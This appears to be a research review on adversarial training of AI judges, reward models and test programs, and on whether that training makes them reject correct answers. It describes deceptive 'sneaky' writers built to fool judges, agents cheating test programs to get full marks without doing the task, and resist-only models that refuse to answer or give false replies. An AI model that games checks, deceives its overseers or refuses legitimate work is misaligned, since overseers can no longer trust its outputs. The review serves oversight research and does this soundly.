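Anil and colleagues prove that, under suitable training conditions, the prover in the number problem learns to send "1" whenever it truthfully can. The judge learns to accept only that symbol and to treat every other symbol as a "no", including those that carry no information.

Within the game, this is sound reasoning. Suppose half of the claims are true, a share *a* of the true ones come with proof, and false claims never give themselves away. Their proof implies that, if we ignore a small smoothing term, the chance that an unproven claim is true is

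(1 − a) ÷ (2 − a).

If 90% of true claims come with proof, an unproven claim has a 9% chance of being true. As the prover learns to prove everything it can, that chance falls to zero.

Ordinary answers are different because people often know the right answer without writing out a proof. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are correct, and 30% of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones come with proof. Then 665 of the 715 answers without proof, or 93%, are correct. A judge that had learned to treat missing proof as a sign of error would reject all 665 of those correct answers. The unhardened restaurant auditors made a similar mistake when they rejected good recommendations because no review confirmed one of the requirements.

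A judge can also demand more proof because its training penalizes false acceptances more than false rejections. If half the answers are wrong and a false acceptance is penalized five times as heavily, the likelihood-ratio threshold for rejection drops from 1 to one-fifth, by the rule derived in *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024). The judge should then reject any answer with more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. With a d' of 2, it would reject about 42% of correct answers.

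The penalty and a changed base rate both lower the threshold for every answer, so behaviour alone may not distinguish them. Treating missing proof as a sign of error mainly harms short answers. It is easy to tell apart from distrust of persuasive writing, because adding a full explanation to a correct answer should make acceptance more likely if the judge expects proof and less likely if it distrusts persuasion. An experimenter could take correct answers that the judge rejected, add the missing step in plain words, and see whether the verdict changes.

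Another test is to let the judge choose between "correct", "wrong" and "not shown". If most of its false rejections move to "not shown", it had been treating missing evidence as evidence of error. If they don't, the result is less clear, because a judge may overlook the third option. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, people could ask for more information before deciding how to respond to an email, but they did so for only 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones.

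### The case for learning to check

Hardening may instead teach the judge to check claims, which would reduce both kinds of error. If training raised d' from 2 to 3 and left the threshold at the midpoint, false rejections among the 950 correct answers would fall from 151 to about 63, and false acceptances among the 50 wrong ones from 8 to about 3. Both would fall even though the threshold for rejecting an answer would still be far too low for a setting where 5% of answers are wrong.

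The judge in the image problem seems to have learned to check the location the prover sent. When the image contained the color the prover was arguing for, the prover sent the location of the plus sign, and the judge accepted the claim. When it didn't, the prover sent the location of the most misleading patch, and the judge looked there and rejected the claim.

Repeated attacks also discourage a judge from relying on shortcuts. By the end of each attack in the hardening loop, whatever style or other cue the judge was using no longer separates wrong solutions from correct ones, so it needs a different cue in the next round. The sneaky writer can remove every difference except that its answers are wrong.

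But a judge can use that difference only if it can find the error. Anil and colleagues' theory assumes that a reliable way of checking exists and that the judge can learn it. Even then, training can get stuck with the judge ignoring the prover. If the judge ignores the prover's messages, training doesn't reward the prover for making them useful, so the judge keeps ignoring them. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained the prover to solve the problem itself, so that its early messages would be useful.

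The kind of feedback may also matter. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, found that people became better at telling phishing from genuine emails when they received detailed feedback rather than only being told whether they were right. The share of phishing emails still affected how readily they called an email phishing, so training can both improve judgment and shift the threshold for suspicion. The hardening loop gives the judge only right-or-wrong labels, like the less effective feedback in the study, though a language model may not learn from feedback as people do.

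## What happened to correct answers when judges were hardened?

Researchers have hardened reward models, test programs and judges of maths solutions, and most of these became harder to fool. Researchers largely don't know how many more correct answers they now reject. The maths experiments come closest to deceptive arguments, but they tested whether a judge ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, and a judge can do that perfectly while rejecting every correct solution. The largest measured loss of correct answers occurred in test programs, when the researchers left out the checks that protect those answers.

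### Judges of maths solutions

Kirchner and colleagues ran a hardening loop on maths problems in which one language model played both the helpful and the sneaky writer. The model's reward was highest when the judge gave its solution an above-average score and the answer suited its role. The judge trained on a separate half of the problems, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

It learned by comparison. Given a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the judge assigned each a score, V, and training reduced

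−log σ(V_correct − V_wrong) + λ × (average of V²),

where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, σ is 0.88 and the first term is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the first term is 2.13. The second term, with a weight λ that the researchers choose, keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, the judge could add any number to all its scores for a problem and the loss would stay the same.

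Kirchner and colleagues measured robustness by how many training steps a new sneaky writer needed to beat the judge, and didn't report a false-acceptance rate. The number of steps generally rose over five rounds. Judges with a hundredth of the writer's compute withstood all three kinds of attack for 8,000 steps in every round after the initial one. Judges with a thousandth of it still lost to two kinds of attack until round 4. Judges as large as the writer did not become more robust.

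The main evidence on correct answers is a ranking test called best-of-n. The researchers took n solutions by the helpful writer to the same problem, half of them correct, and checked whether the highest-scoring solution was correct. The highest-scoring solution was correct more often in later rounds. But each round's judge scored solutions from that round's writer, which had been trained to get high scores from that judge. The improvement could come from a better judge, from solutions that are easier to judge, or from both.

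A variant of the experiment dropped the two roles and rewarded the writer only for high scores. The judge trained on correct and wrong solutions by the same writer, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising the deceiver's habits. These judges generally became harder to exploit too, and the one judge that took the ranking test got better at it.

### Why a ranking cannot count false rejections

Suppose three judges each score eight solutions to a problem, four correct and four wrong, and accept any solution that scores above zero. (The scores are invented.)

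| | Scores of correct solutions | Scores of wrong solutions | Top-scoring solution | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced judge | 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | correct | 0 of 4 |
| The same judge, 5 points lower | −1, −2, −3, −4 | −6, −7, −8, −9 | correct | 4 of 4 |
| A judge that likes one format | 5, −2, −2, −2 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | correct | 3 of 4 |

All three judges pass the best-of-eight test. The second judge ranks the solutions exactly as the first does and rejects all of them. The third ranks most of the correct solutions below every wrong one, but the test doesn't detect this because it uses only the top score.

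The λ term discourages the second judge during training, because its average squared score is 32.5, compared with 7.5 for the balanced judge. But the term applies only to the solutions in the training mix. If everyday answers all scored 5 points lower because they lacked the layout the helpful writer had learned, training would not correct it.

The measure of attack difficulty also can't show whether a judge has started marking every solution down. In two of the three attacks, the sneaky writer won once at least 95% of its answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful writer's correct ones. A judge that marked everything down by the same amount would lower both writers' scores equally, so the attack would be no harder. General suspicion alone therefore can't explain the gains in robustness. The judges probably got better at separating these writers'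 right and wrong solutions, though they may also have become more suspicious.

Kirchner and colleagues want the judge to accept most of the helpful writer's correct solutions. However, they do not report what share it accepted, either in their main results or in their appendices on judge size and alternative attacks.

Seventy-five people judged the helpful writer's solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They were faster and more accurate on solutions from later rounds. But they had no training on sneaky solutions and never learned whether their verdicts were right, so they were not hardened judges. Their improvement shows that the solutions had become easier to check.

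### A judge that scores each solution separately

Kim and Lee used a training method that makes false rejections easy to count. In their game, a solver works out the answer and a faithful translator rewrites its solution in a form the judge can check, while a sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer. The judge estimates the probability, v, that a solution is correct. Its loss is −log v for a correct solution and −log(1 − v) for a wrong one. If it gives a correct solution a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3, however low it scores the wrong ones. The natural threshold is 0.5, and an experimenter could count the correct solutions scored below it.

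Kim and Lee instead report the accuracy of the writers. The faithful translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems and was right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver. A writer they trained in roughly the original way was right only 22.3% of the time. A program calculates these figures by comparing the answers with a key, so the translator would still be 56.9% accurate if the judge rejected everything it wrote.

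The accuracy that writers lose in these games doesn't measure how often judges reject correct answers. According to Kim and Lee, the helpful writer in the original experiment reached about 60% accuracy, while one trained only to be correct reached 80%. A suspicious judge might have contributed to this gap by steering the writer away from ways of writing solutions in which it solved more problems. But Kirchner and colleagues suspect that sharing one model between the two roles hurt the helpful writer late in each round. Kim and Lee add that the writer had no room to reason before it began its proof.

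Kim and Lee also plot the judge's average scores, as log odds, but the averages don't show how many solutions the judge rejects. If correct solutions average 2, they might all score 2 and pass, or half might score 6 and pass while the other half score −2 and fail.

The training mix gives some reason to expect false rejections. Half of the solutions come from the sneaky translator, and nearly all of these are wrong if it works as intended. The other half come from the faithful translator, which reproduces the solver's mistakes. Unless the researchers rebalanced the mix, about 72% of the solutions were wrong, and a judge trained on individual solutions learns that base rate. With a d' of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, such a judge would reject about 29% of correct solutions, compared with 16% for one trained on a balanced mix. These rates are calculated rather than measured, and the real judge may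 separate correct from incorrect solutions much better.

### Reward models and ordinary preferences

Reward models score responses to all sorts of requests, so tests of them come closer to everyday use. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) hardened such models against bad responses that scored highly, though these were not arguments for wrong answers. They found the responses by training an attacker to write text that one reward model scored high and another scored very low.

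In each of two rounds, the researchers added about 1,000 new pairs to the human preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged set. Each new pair ranked a normal response with an above-average score over an attack response. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A language model trained with the hardened reward model also kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model.

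The hardened model was tested on ordinary data using RewardBench, a public benchmark in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | Hardened reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Chat-Hard | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Overall | 83.3% | 84.0% |

The hardened model did slightly worse in the easiest category and better in the hardest. The differences are small and have no error bars, so they may be due to chance. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each reward model to keep. That makes the comparison less useful for detecting harm, because a version that hardening had made worse on these pairs would be less likely to be kept.

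Like the maths ranking, RewardBench can't detect a drop in scores that affects all responses equally. Such a drop would do no harm in the kind of reinforcement learning used in this experiment, because the method compares several attempts at the same request and an equal drop cancels out. But the reward model could be over-skeptical if a developer used it with a fixed cut-off, for example to select training data or to block responses before users see them.

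Some of the new training pairs may be mislabeled. No person checked them, and the attack responses counted as worse because two reward models disagreed about them. If an attack response isn't really worse, training on it teaches the judge to reject an acceptable answer that happens to be unusual. When the researchers attacked two larger reward models, human annotators confirmed 83% and 79% of the sampled attacks. However, the researchers did not harden those two models, and in a simulated setting with the smaller models nearly all the attacks were genuine.

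In the simulated setting, models did best when the reward model used to train them had been hardened on around 1,000 attack pairs, and worse when it had been hardened on more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the attack responses resemble one another. They measured this on the trained models' output, so the decline doesn't show that the reward model had become too strict.

### When test programs reject honest work

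Judges can also be test programs, which grade agents (language models that carry out tasks on a computer) by checking whether the finished files and programs behave as they should. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) hardened such tests against agents that try to earn full marks without doing the task. Nobody trained these tests, so they can't have learned to penalize a style of writing. But the experiment still comes close to measuring false rejections, because the researchers also ran agents that were just trying to do the task.

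They first isolated each test program from the agent's workspace. A weaker language model then looked for ways to cheat, and another model call repaired the program after each success, for up to 15 rounds. There was no training mix, but three checks played a similar part by protecting legitimate work:

- A reviewer rejected repairs that changed what counted as completing the task.
- The repaired program had to pass a stored set of legitimate solutions.
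- A fresh agent, which had seen neither the tests nor a solution, had to be able to complete the task.

The next table gives the results for three stronger agents. "Successful cheating" is the share of attempts that succeeded when an agent was told to cheat but given no hints about known weaknesses. "Ordinary attempts passed" is the share that received full marks when an agent was told to do the task.

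| Tasks | Agent | Successful cheating, before → after | Ordinary attempts passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% → 0.0% | 95.6% → 96.9% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 0.0% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
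| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% → 1.9% | 92.5% → 90.6% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0% → 20.2% | 94.2% → 90.3% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% → 35.1% | 95.3% → 90.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% → 27.5% | 92.5% → 84.5% |

Hardening had little visible effect on ordinary work on Terminal Bench and KernelBench. Claude Opus 5, for instance, lost 1.9 points on Terminal Bench, or six attempts out of 306. On SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, all three agents passed less often after hardening. Isolating the test programs had not lowered the rates of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their drop came entirely from the repairs. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop came from the isolation.

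These pass rates depend on both the quality of the agent's work and the strictness of the program. If the agents worked equally well before and after hardening, and the original programs passed only correct work, then the hardened SETA programs rejected about 9% of the Gemini work that the originals would have accepted, and 4% to 5% for the other two agents.

The true rate of false rejection could be lower than measured, because nobody checked whether the ordinary attempts that passed had really completed the task, so some of the lost passes may have been undeserved. It could also be higher, because the researchers kept only 155 of 241 SETA tasks. They dropped any task for which the isolated program rejected the reference solution, or which the weaker model couldn't then solve. The first step of hardening may therefore have already made the program reject correct work on some of the 86 dropped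 tasks.

Removing the three checks gives the clearest evidence of over-skepticism. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on Terminal Bench when the cheating agents could read the test program, which makes cheating much easier.

| Version of the test programs | Successful cheating | Ordinary attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Hardened, with all three checks | 63.1% | 91.2% |
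| Hardened, without replaying stored solutions | 65.7% | 87.6% |
| Hardened, without any checks | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 attempts are cheating and the rest are ordinary. At these rates, hardening with all the checks would stop about 18 successful cheats and lose about 18 ordinary passes. Hardening without the checks would stop about 21 cheats and lose about 208 ordinary passes. Leaving out the checks would be worthwhile only if a successful cheat were about 68 times as bad as a lost pass. If half of all attempts were cheating, the ratio would be less than 4.

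The damage appeared after only two rounds of repair, when the pass rate for ordinary attempts was 74.8% without the checks and 92.8% with them. It also appeared when the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each program and made a single repair. After that repair, the pass rate for ordinary attempts was 83.0% without the checks and 93.8% with them, and the cheating rate was 72.5% without them and 83.3% with them.

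After one repair, a hardened program accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but rejected a new, equally legitimate one because its list of files to collect left out a file that the new solution needed. The mistake was exposed only because the fresh agent happened to write such a solution. Zeng and colleagues report that the next repair restored the file and kept the new protection against cheating. A language model trained on one helpful writer's solutions could fail in a similar way.

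### Judges hardened against empty answers

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) hardened language-model judges against responses that contain no real answer, training each judge on 10,000 examples, half of them labeled correct. False acceptances fell sharply, and the judges still accepted at least 99.92% of correct answers.

That figure may not hold for answers in other formats because, as Li and colleagues point out, those correct answers had the same format as the ones in the training data. For other formats, they rely on an indirect check. In reinforcement learning, true accuracy on free-form answers was 19.0% with a hardened judge and 15.4% with the unhardened one. A judge that rejected most correct answers would probably have prevented that gain, but the check doesn't rule out a moderate rise in false rejections.

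In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding many training examples labeled "wrong" would bias a judge toward rejecting answers. They added 20,000 such examples, all empty responses, to 160,000 ordinary ones and compared the resulting judge with one trained from the same model on the ordinary examples alone. False acceptances of empty responses, already rare, fell close to zero.

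On ordinary answers, the two judges were almost equal. Agreement with human verdicts on 500 answers was 0.90 for the hardened judge and 0.91 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hardened judge's accuracy was 94.5% on one public test, compared with 95.0% for the other judge, and 84.4% on a harder test, compared with 82.5%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the added examples did no harm to normal judging. That seems right for overall accuracy, but these scores don't separate false rejections from false acceptances.

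Even if judges trained to reject empty responses reject no more correct answers than before, the same may not hold for judges trained against deceptive arguments. Unlike an empty response, a deceptive argument resembles an honest one in most respects, so a judge that learns to reject it has many more ways to wrongly reject honest arguments.

### Judges trained on debates

Debates would supply the right kind of training data, since one side argues in natural language for a wrong answer. Radhakrishnan's 2023 progress update on debate research at Anthropic describes such an experiment. According to Kirchner and colleagues, debaters became more convincing and judges became more accurate after he trained both. They add that this line of work mostly uses questions about a fictional story, with verified quotations from the text as evidence.

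Greater accuracy in a debate wouldn't show how the judge treats an answer on its own. A judge that has to choose between two answers can't reject both. If it trusts each debater 30% less than before, it may well pick the same winner, and the results won't show its suspicion. The same judge might reject the winning answer if it had to decide whether to accept that answer alone.

None of these papers reports how often a judge trained on misleading natural-language arguments rejects correct answers to everyday questions, or how training changed that rate. Kirchner and colleagues trained their judge on convincing wrong solutions but did not publish how often it accepted correct ones. Li and colleagues published an acceptance rate, but their judges had learned to reject empty answers.

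## What happened when models and people were taught to resist persuasion?

Studies of judges trained against deceptive arguments mostly don't report how often those judges reject correct arguments, but researchers have measured false rejections in similar tasks. Some trained language models to keep their answers when another model argued against them. Others taught people the tricks behind false news, then checked whether they also distrusted true news. This evidence is indirect, because a model defending its own answer or a person rating headlines isn't a judge trained against deceptive arguments.

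### Models trained to hold their ground

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small language models answer trivia questions separately and then discuss them for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. Some prompts told it to persuade the other model by logic, by emotion or by claiming expertise, and others told it to resist persuasion or to give way. The result was a tree of possible conversations, in which each reply had a score:

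score = 1 if the reply's answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the scores of the replies that directly follow it

A reply that only says "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads to correct answers later. The researchers paired different replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. Some pairs rewarded a model for keeping a correct answer, and others rewarded it for giving up a wrong one. The researchers trained one version of each model only on the first kind (resist-only), one only on the second (accept-only), and one on equal numbers of both (balanced).

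In half of the test conversations, the model had given a correct answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model had given a wrong answer and the other speaker argued for the correct one. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model | Training | Kept a correct answer | Adopted a correct answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
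| | resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| | balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | none | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training made Mistral-7B much harder to persuade of anything. If keeping a correct answer counts as a hit and failing to adopt one counts as a false rejection, its criterion (c) moved from about 0.5 to −0.6, while its sensitivity (d') hardly changed, from −0.3 to −0.4. These figures are rough because a model could also fail by giving a third answer, which is part of why both d' values are below zero. The shift was almost entirely in the threshold, and it barely changed overall accuracy.

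Some of the lost acceptance came from damage to the model's general ability, not from suspicion. With resist-only training, the share of trivia questions that Mistral-7B answered correctly before being challenged fell from 53.5% to 38.6%, though this varied a lot between runs. If its acceptance of correct arguments had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 47%, but it was 22%. The damage to general ability therefore probably explains less than half of the drop in acceptance.

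Resist-only training did more serious damage to Llama-3.1-70B. Some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions, and average accuracy before any challenge fell from 73.1% to 43.9%. A model that had only become more suspicious should have kept more of its correct answers, but this one kept slightly fewer. Its fall in acceptance from 61.5% to 13.7%, the largest in the table, is therefore poor evidence of over-skepticism.

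Little in the training of the resist-only models discouraged stubbornness. Their training examples rewarded holding out against wrong arguments, which a model could do by never changing its answer. The researchers also chose which saved version to keep by testing only on resistance examples. One resist-only model answered that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. When told that Martin Peters had scored too, it falsely replied that Peters's goal was an own goal by a German player.

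The resist-only results are a better guide to how a judge might behave if trained on deceptive arguments alone than if trained in the hardening loop, where half of the solutions are correct.

### What balanced training changed

The balanced versions had the best overall accuracy for all three models. Mistral-7B's d' rose to about 0.3 and its c ended near zero, so it had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones and less ready to give way. It still adopted fewer correct answers than before training (59.2% against 65.6%). The two Llama models improved at both adopting correct answers and resisting wrong ones.

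Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the balanced Llama-3.1-8B would keep its answer in a conversation and when it would switch to the other speaker's. Their predictions were right about 96% of the time. The only significant factors were the probabilities the model assigned to its current answer and to the alternative, and how confident either speaker sounded had no detectable effect. This is encouraging for judges, because it suggests that training on arguments from both sides can teach a model to weigh the answer itself rather than how it is presented. But this works only when the model has some information about which answer is more likely, so it could still accept a plausible wrong answer to a question beyond its knowledge.

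Balance had a price in protection against deliberate misinformation. In another test, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report how often each model gave in:

| Model | No extra training | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.0% | 17.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 29.9% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60.8% | 15.1% | 22.7% |

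The paper reports that balanced training consistently improves resistance to misinformation. The results support this for the Llama models, but Mistral-7B improved by only two points, less than the variation between runs. On one of the four question sets, a collection of common misconceptions, the balanced Mistral-7B gave in 55.2% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the original model. A developer who cared only about attacks might well prefer the resist-only version and discover its other behaviors later.

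Those habits also matter when models work together. The researchers paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and asked them to agree on answers. The resist-only 70B model kept disagreeing, sometimes refused to answer, and lowered its partner's accuracy. With the balanced version, the pair averaged about 74% accuracy, compared with about 72% for the original models, and the order in which the models spoke mattered much less.

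### People who play misinformation games

Psychologists have tried something similar with people, called inoculation. Like a vaccine, a weakened dose of manipulation is meant to prepare people for the real thing. In the browser game *Bad News*, the player spends about 15 minutes as a producer of fake news, gaining followers with techniques such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. To test the games, researchers asked people to rate true and false news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing.

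Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five papers on these games. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), and bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher numbers mean that people more readily call news false. The table shows some of their results.

| Experiment | People | AUC, before → after | Bias, before → after |
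|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, survey inside the game | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, players | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, control group | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, players | 58 | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, control group | 60 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, players | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
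| *Go Viral!*, 2021, control group | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

In every row, players became readier to call news false, and by more than the control group where there was one. The change isn't enormous. For the 58 players in 2021, it is roughly what would happen if a reader who sorted news with a single cut-off went from dismissing 18% of true items to dismissing 23%. (That conversion assumes bell curves of equal width, and the published bias is an average over several cut-offs.)

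The paper's title slightly overstates its results. In the largest data set, AUC rose by 0.03, which the paper describes as an almost negligible effect. But that increase means people trusted a random false item more than a random true one 9% of the time instead of 12%, a quarter less often. That survey had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from rating the same five items twice. In the *Go Viral!* experiment, the control group improved nearly as much as the players did.

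The choice of test items seems to matter too. In one *Bad News* experiment from 2020, bias rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on one set of headlines but only from 0.14 to 0.17 on the other, and the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that a change in measured bias doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their threshold for calling a story true. All news might instead have come to look less true to them. Either way, people reject more true stories, and a judge would likewise reject more correct answers if every answer started to look more suspicious.

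They argue that wrongly rejecting the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. For example, someone who disbelieves sound evidence about vaccines may do more harm than someone who believes that phone masts spread COVID-19. They also cite a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues, in which a general warning about misleading posts on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Giving people such a warning is like telling a judge model to be conservative.

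### The case that inoculation works

Later analyses are more favorable to inoculation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20. If people had just become more suspicious of everything, they would have rated real information as less credible too.

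Average ratings can mislead, though. Higham and his co-authors warn that the gap between the average ratings of true and false items depends on where people place the cut-offs between points on the scale. Suppose a reader gives convincing true headlines a 7 and false ones a 4, then becomes slightly less trusting of everything. The true headlines may still get a 7 while the false ones drop to 3. The gap has widened from three points to four, but the reader is no better at telling true news from false. People who had only become more willing to use the ends of the scale would also produce the pattern in the meta-analysis, with false items rated lower and true ones higher.

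That objection applies less to Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), who separated discrimination from bias in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more uniformly skeptical. They conclude that inoculation can be used widely without damaging trust in credible news.

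The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this persuasive but not decisive, since all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If their false items shared obvious and unrealistic signs of being false, participants could do well in every experiment by learning those signs, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem. Stafford also points to independently collected data in which measures against misinformation made people more skeptical. The same worry applies to a judge tested only on the sneaky writer it trained against.

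In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, participants who received an inoculation focused on accuracy became slightly better at spotting false statements that argued for delaying climate action. Their judgments of true statements stayed about the same, whether the statements favoured action or delay, so the training did not make them generally suspicious. The benefit was narrow, though, because their judgments of false statements that favoured action also stayed about the same.

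The dispute is still open, and I would not be surprised by either result if a new game were tested on new headlines. A developer should not assume that lessons about deception leave trust in honest sources intact.

### Human judges with one adviser

Two experiments put people in a role much closer to a judge's. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave judges a hard question about a short story they hadn't read and two possible answers. An adviser who had read the story argued for one answer, chosen at random, and so was wrong half the time. The judge could ask questions, and the adviser could show short verified quotations from the story.

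These judges had some of the experience that hardening provides. They often met dishonest advisers, learned the correct answer after each session, and belonged to a group whose members also took turns arguing. But Michael and colleagues did not compare them with judges who lacked that experience, so the results show the judges' threshold but not what changed it.

| Adviser | Judge right when the adviser was dishonest | Judge right when the adviser was honest | d' | c |
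|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 74% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Human | 60% | about 88% | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The 88% is an estimate based on the judges' overall accuracy of 74%, assuming half of the human advisers were honest. The values of d' and c are calculated from the accuracies.

With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges rejected 26% of the correct answers it argued for. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was bad at lying, and that judges who caught it in a lie could conclude its answer was wrong. When it was honest, there was no lie to catch, so judges could never be quite sure. But the difference in mistakes between honest and dishonest advisers may be due to chance. There were only 76 sessions, and if they were evenly split, judges made about ten mistakes with honest advisers and five with dishonest ones.

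Those error rates would be a problem where advisers are usually right. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the judges would catch about 44 of them but also reject about 247 correct answers, so 85% of their rejections would be mistakes.

Human advisers lied more skilfully, and the judges believed them too often. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness with AI advisers. Its human judges were right 78% of the time overall but struggled most when the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

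The AI advisers in that experiment were designed to be more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most convincing. When Khan and colleagues tested this method on a language-model judge, it helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones. Their human judges also received no feedback after their initial training, so they had less chance to learn from being fooled. Either difference could explain why these human judges trusted AI advisers too much, while the judges in the earlier experiment, if anything, trusted them too little.

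## How should a hardened judge be tested on ordinary answers?

Someone with access to a judge before and after hardening could measure how the training changes its false rejections of everyday answers in four steps:

1. Collect ordinary questions, with correct answers to some and wrong answers to others.
2. Write each answer in a plain style and a persuasive style, with the same conclusion and the same reasoning.
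3. Give every version to three judges: the original judge, the hardened judge, and a control judge that has had the same amount of training without deceptive arguments.
4. For each judge, work out the share of answers it rejects in each of four cells: correct and plain, correct and persuasive, wrong and plain, wrong and persuasive.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* used a similar design for unhardened judges.

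### Reading the four cells

The table shows the share of answers rejected in each cell before hardening and under each of four possible effects of hardening. The numbers are invented. They assume a judge that has a sensitivity (d') of 2 and becomes more lenient in response to persuasion, as most of the multimodal judges did.

| | Correct, plain | Correct, persuasive | Wrong, plain | Wrong, persuasive |
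|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 10% | 5% | 76% | 63% |
| General suspicion | 25% | 14% | 91% | 82% |
| Distrust of style | 10% | 32% | 76% | 94% |
| Indifference to style | 10% | 10% | 76% | 76% |
| Real improvement | 6% | 2% | 92% | 85% |

A judge that has become more suspicious in general rejects more answers in all four cells, while a judge that has really improved rejects more only when the answers are wrong. A developer who tested only wrong answers could hardly tell the two judges apart, because their rejection rates in the last two columns are nearly the same.

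The test for distrust of style is whether the judge rejects persuasive correct answers more often than plain versions of the same answers. Distrust leaves the rejection rate for plain answers unchanged but raises the rate for persuasive ones above it. A judge that has become indifferent to style also wrongly rejects more persuasive answers than before, 10% instead of 5%, but only because it has stopped giving them extra credit. That is a different problem, though it may still be a bad trade where nobody is trying to deceive the judge.

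Real results will probably mix these patterns, so it helps to calculate d' and the criterion (c) separately for each style.

The plain and persuasive versions of an answer must contain the same reasoning. If the persuasive version also fills in a missing step, a judge that treats missing proof as a sign of error will appear to favor persuasion when it is responding to the added step. The experimenter should also use several kinds of persuasion. The multimodal study tested 41 techniques, all of which three language models rated as more rhetorical than a plain explanation. But the techniques with higher ratings misled the judges no more than the others did, and which techniques worked best varied considerably between judges. A test with only one technique could easily miss the one that a particular judge has learned to distrust.

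### What else could have changed the verdicts

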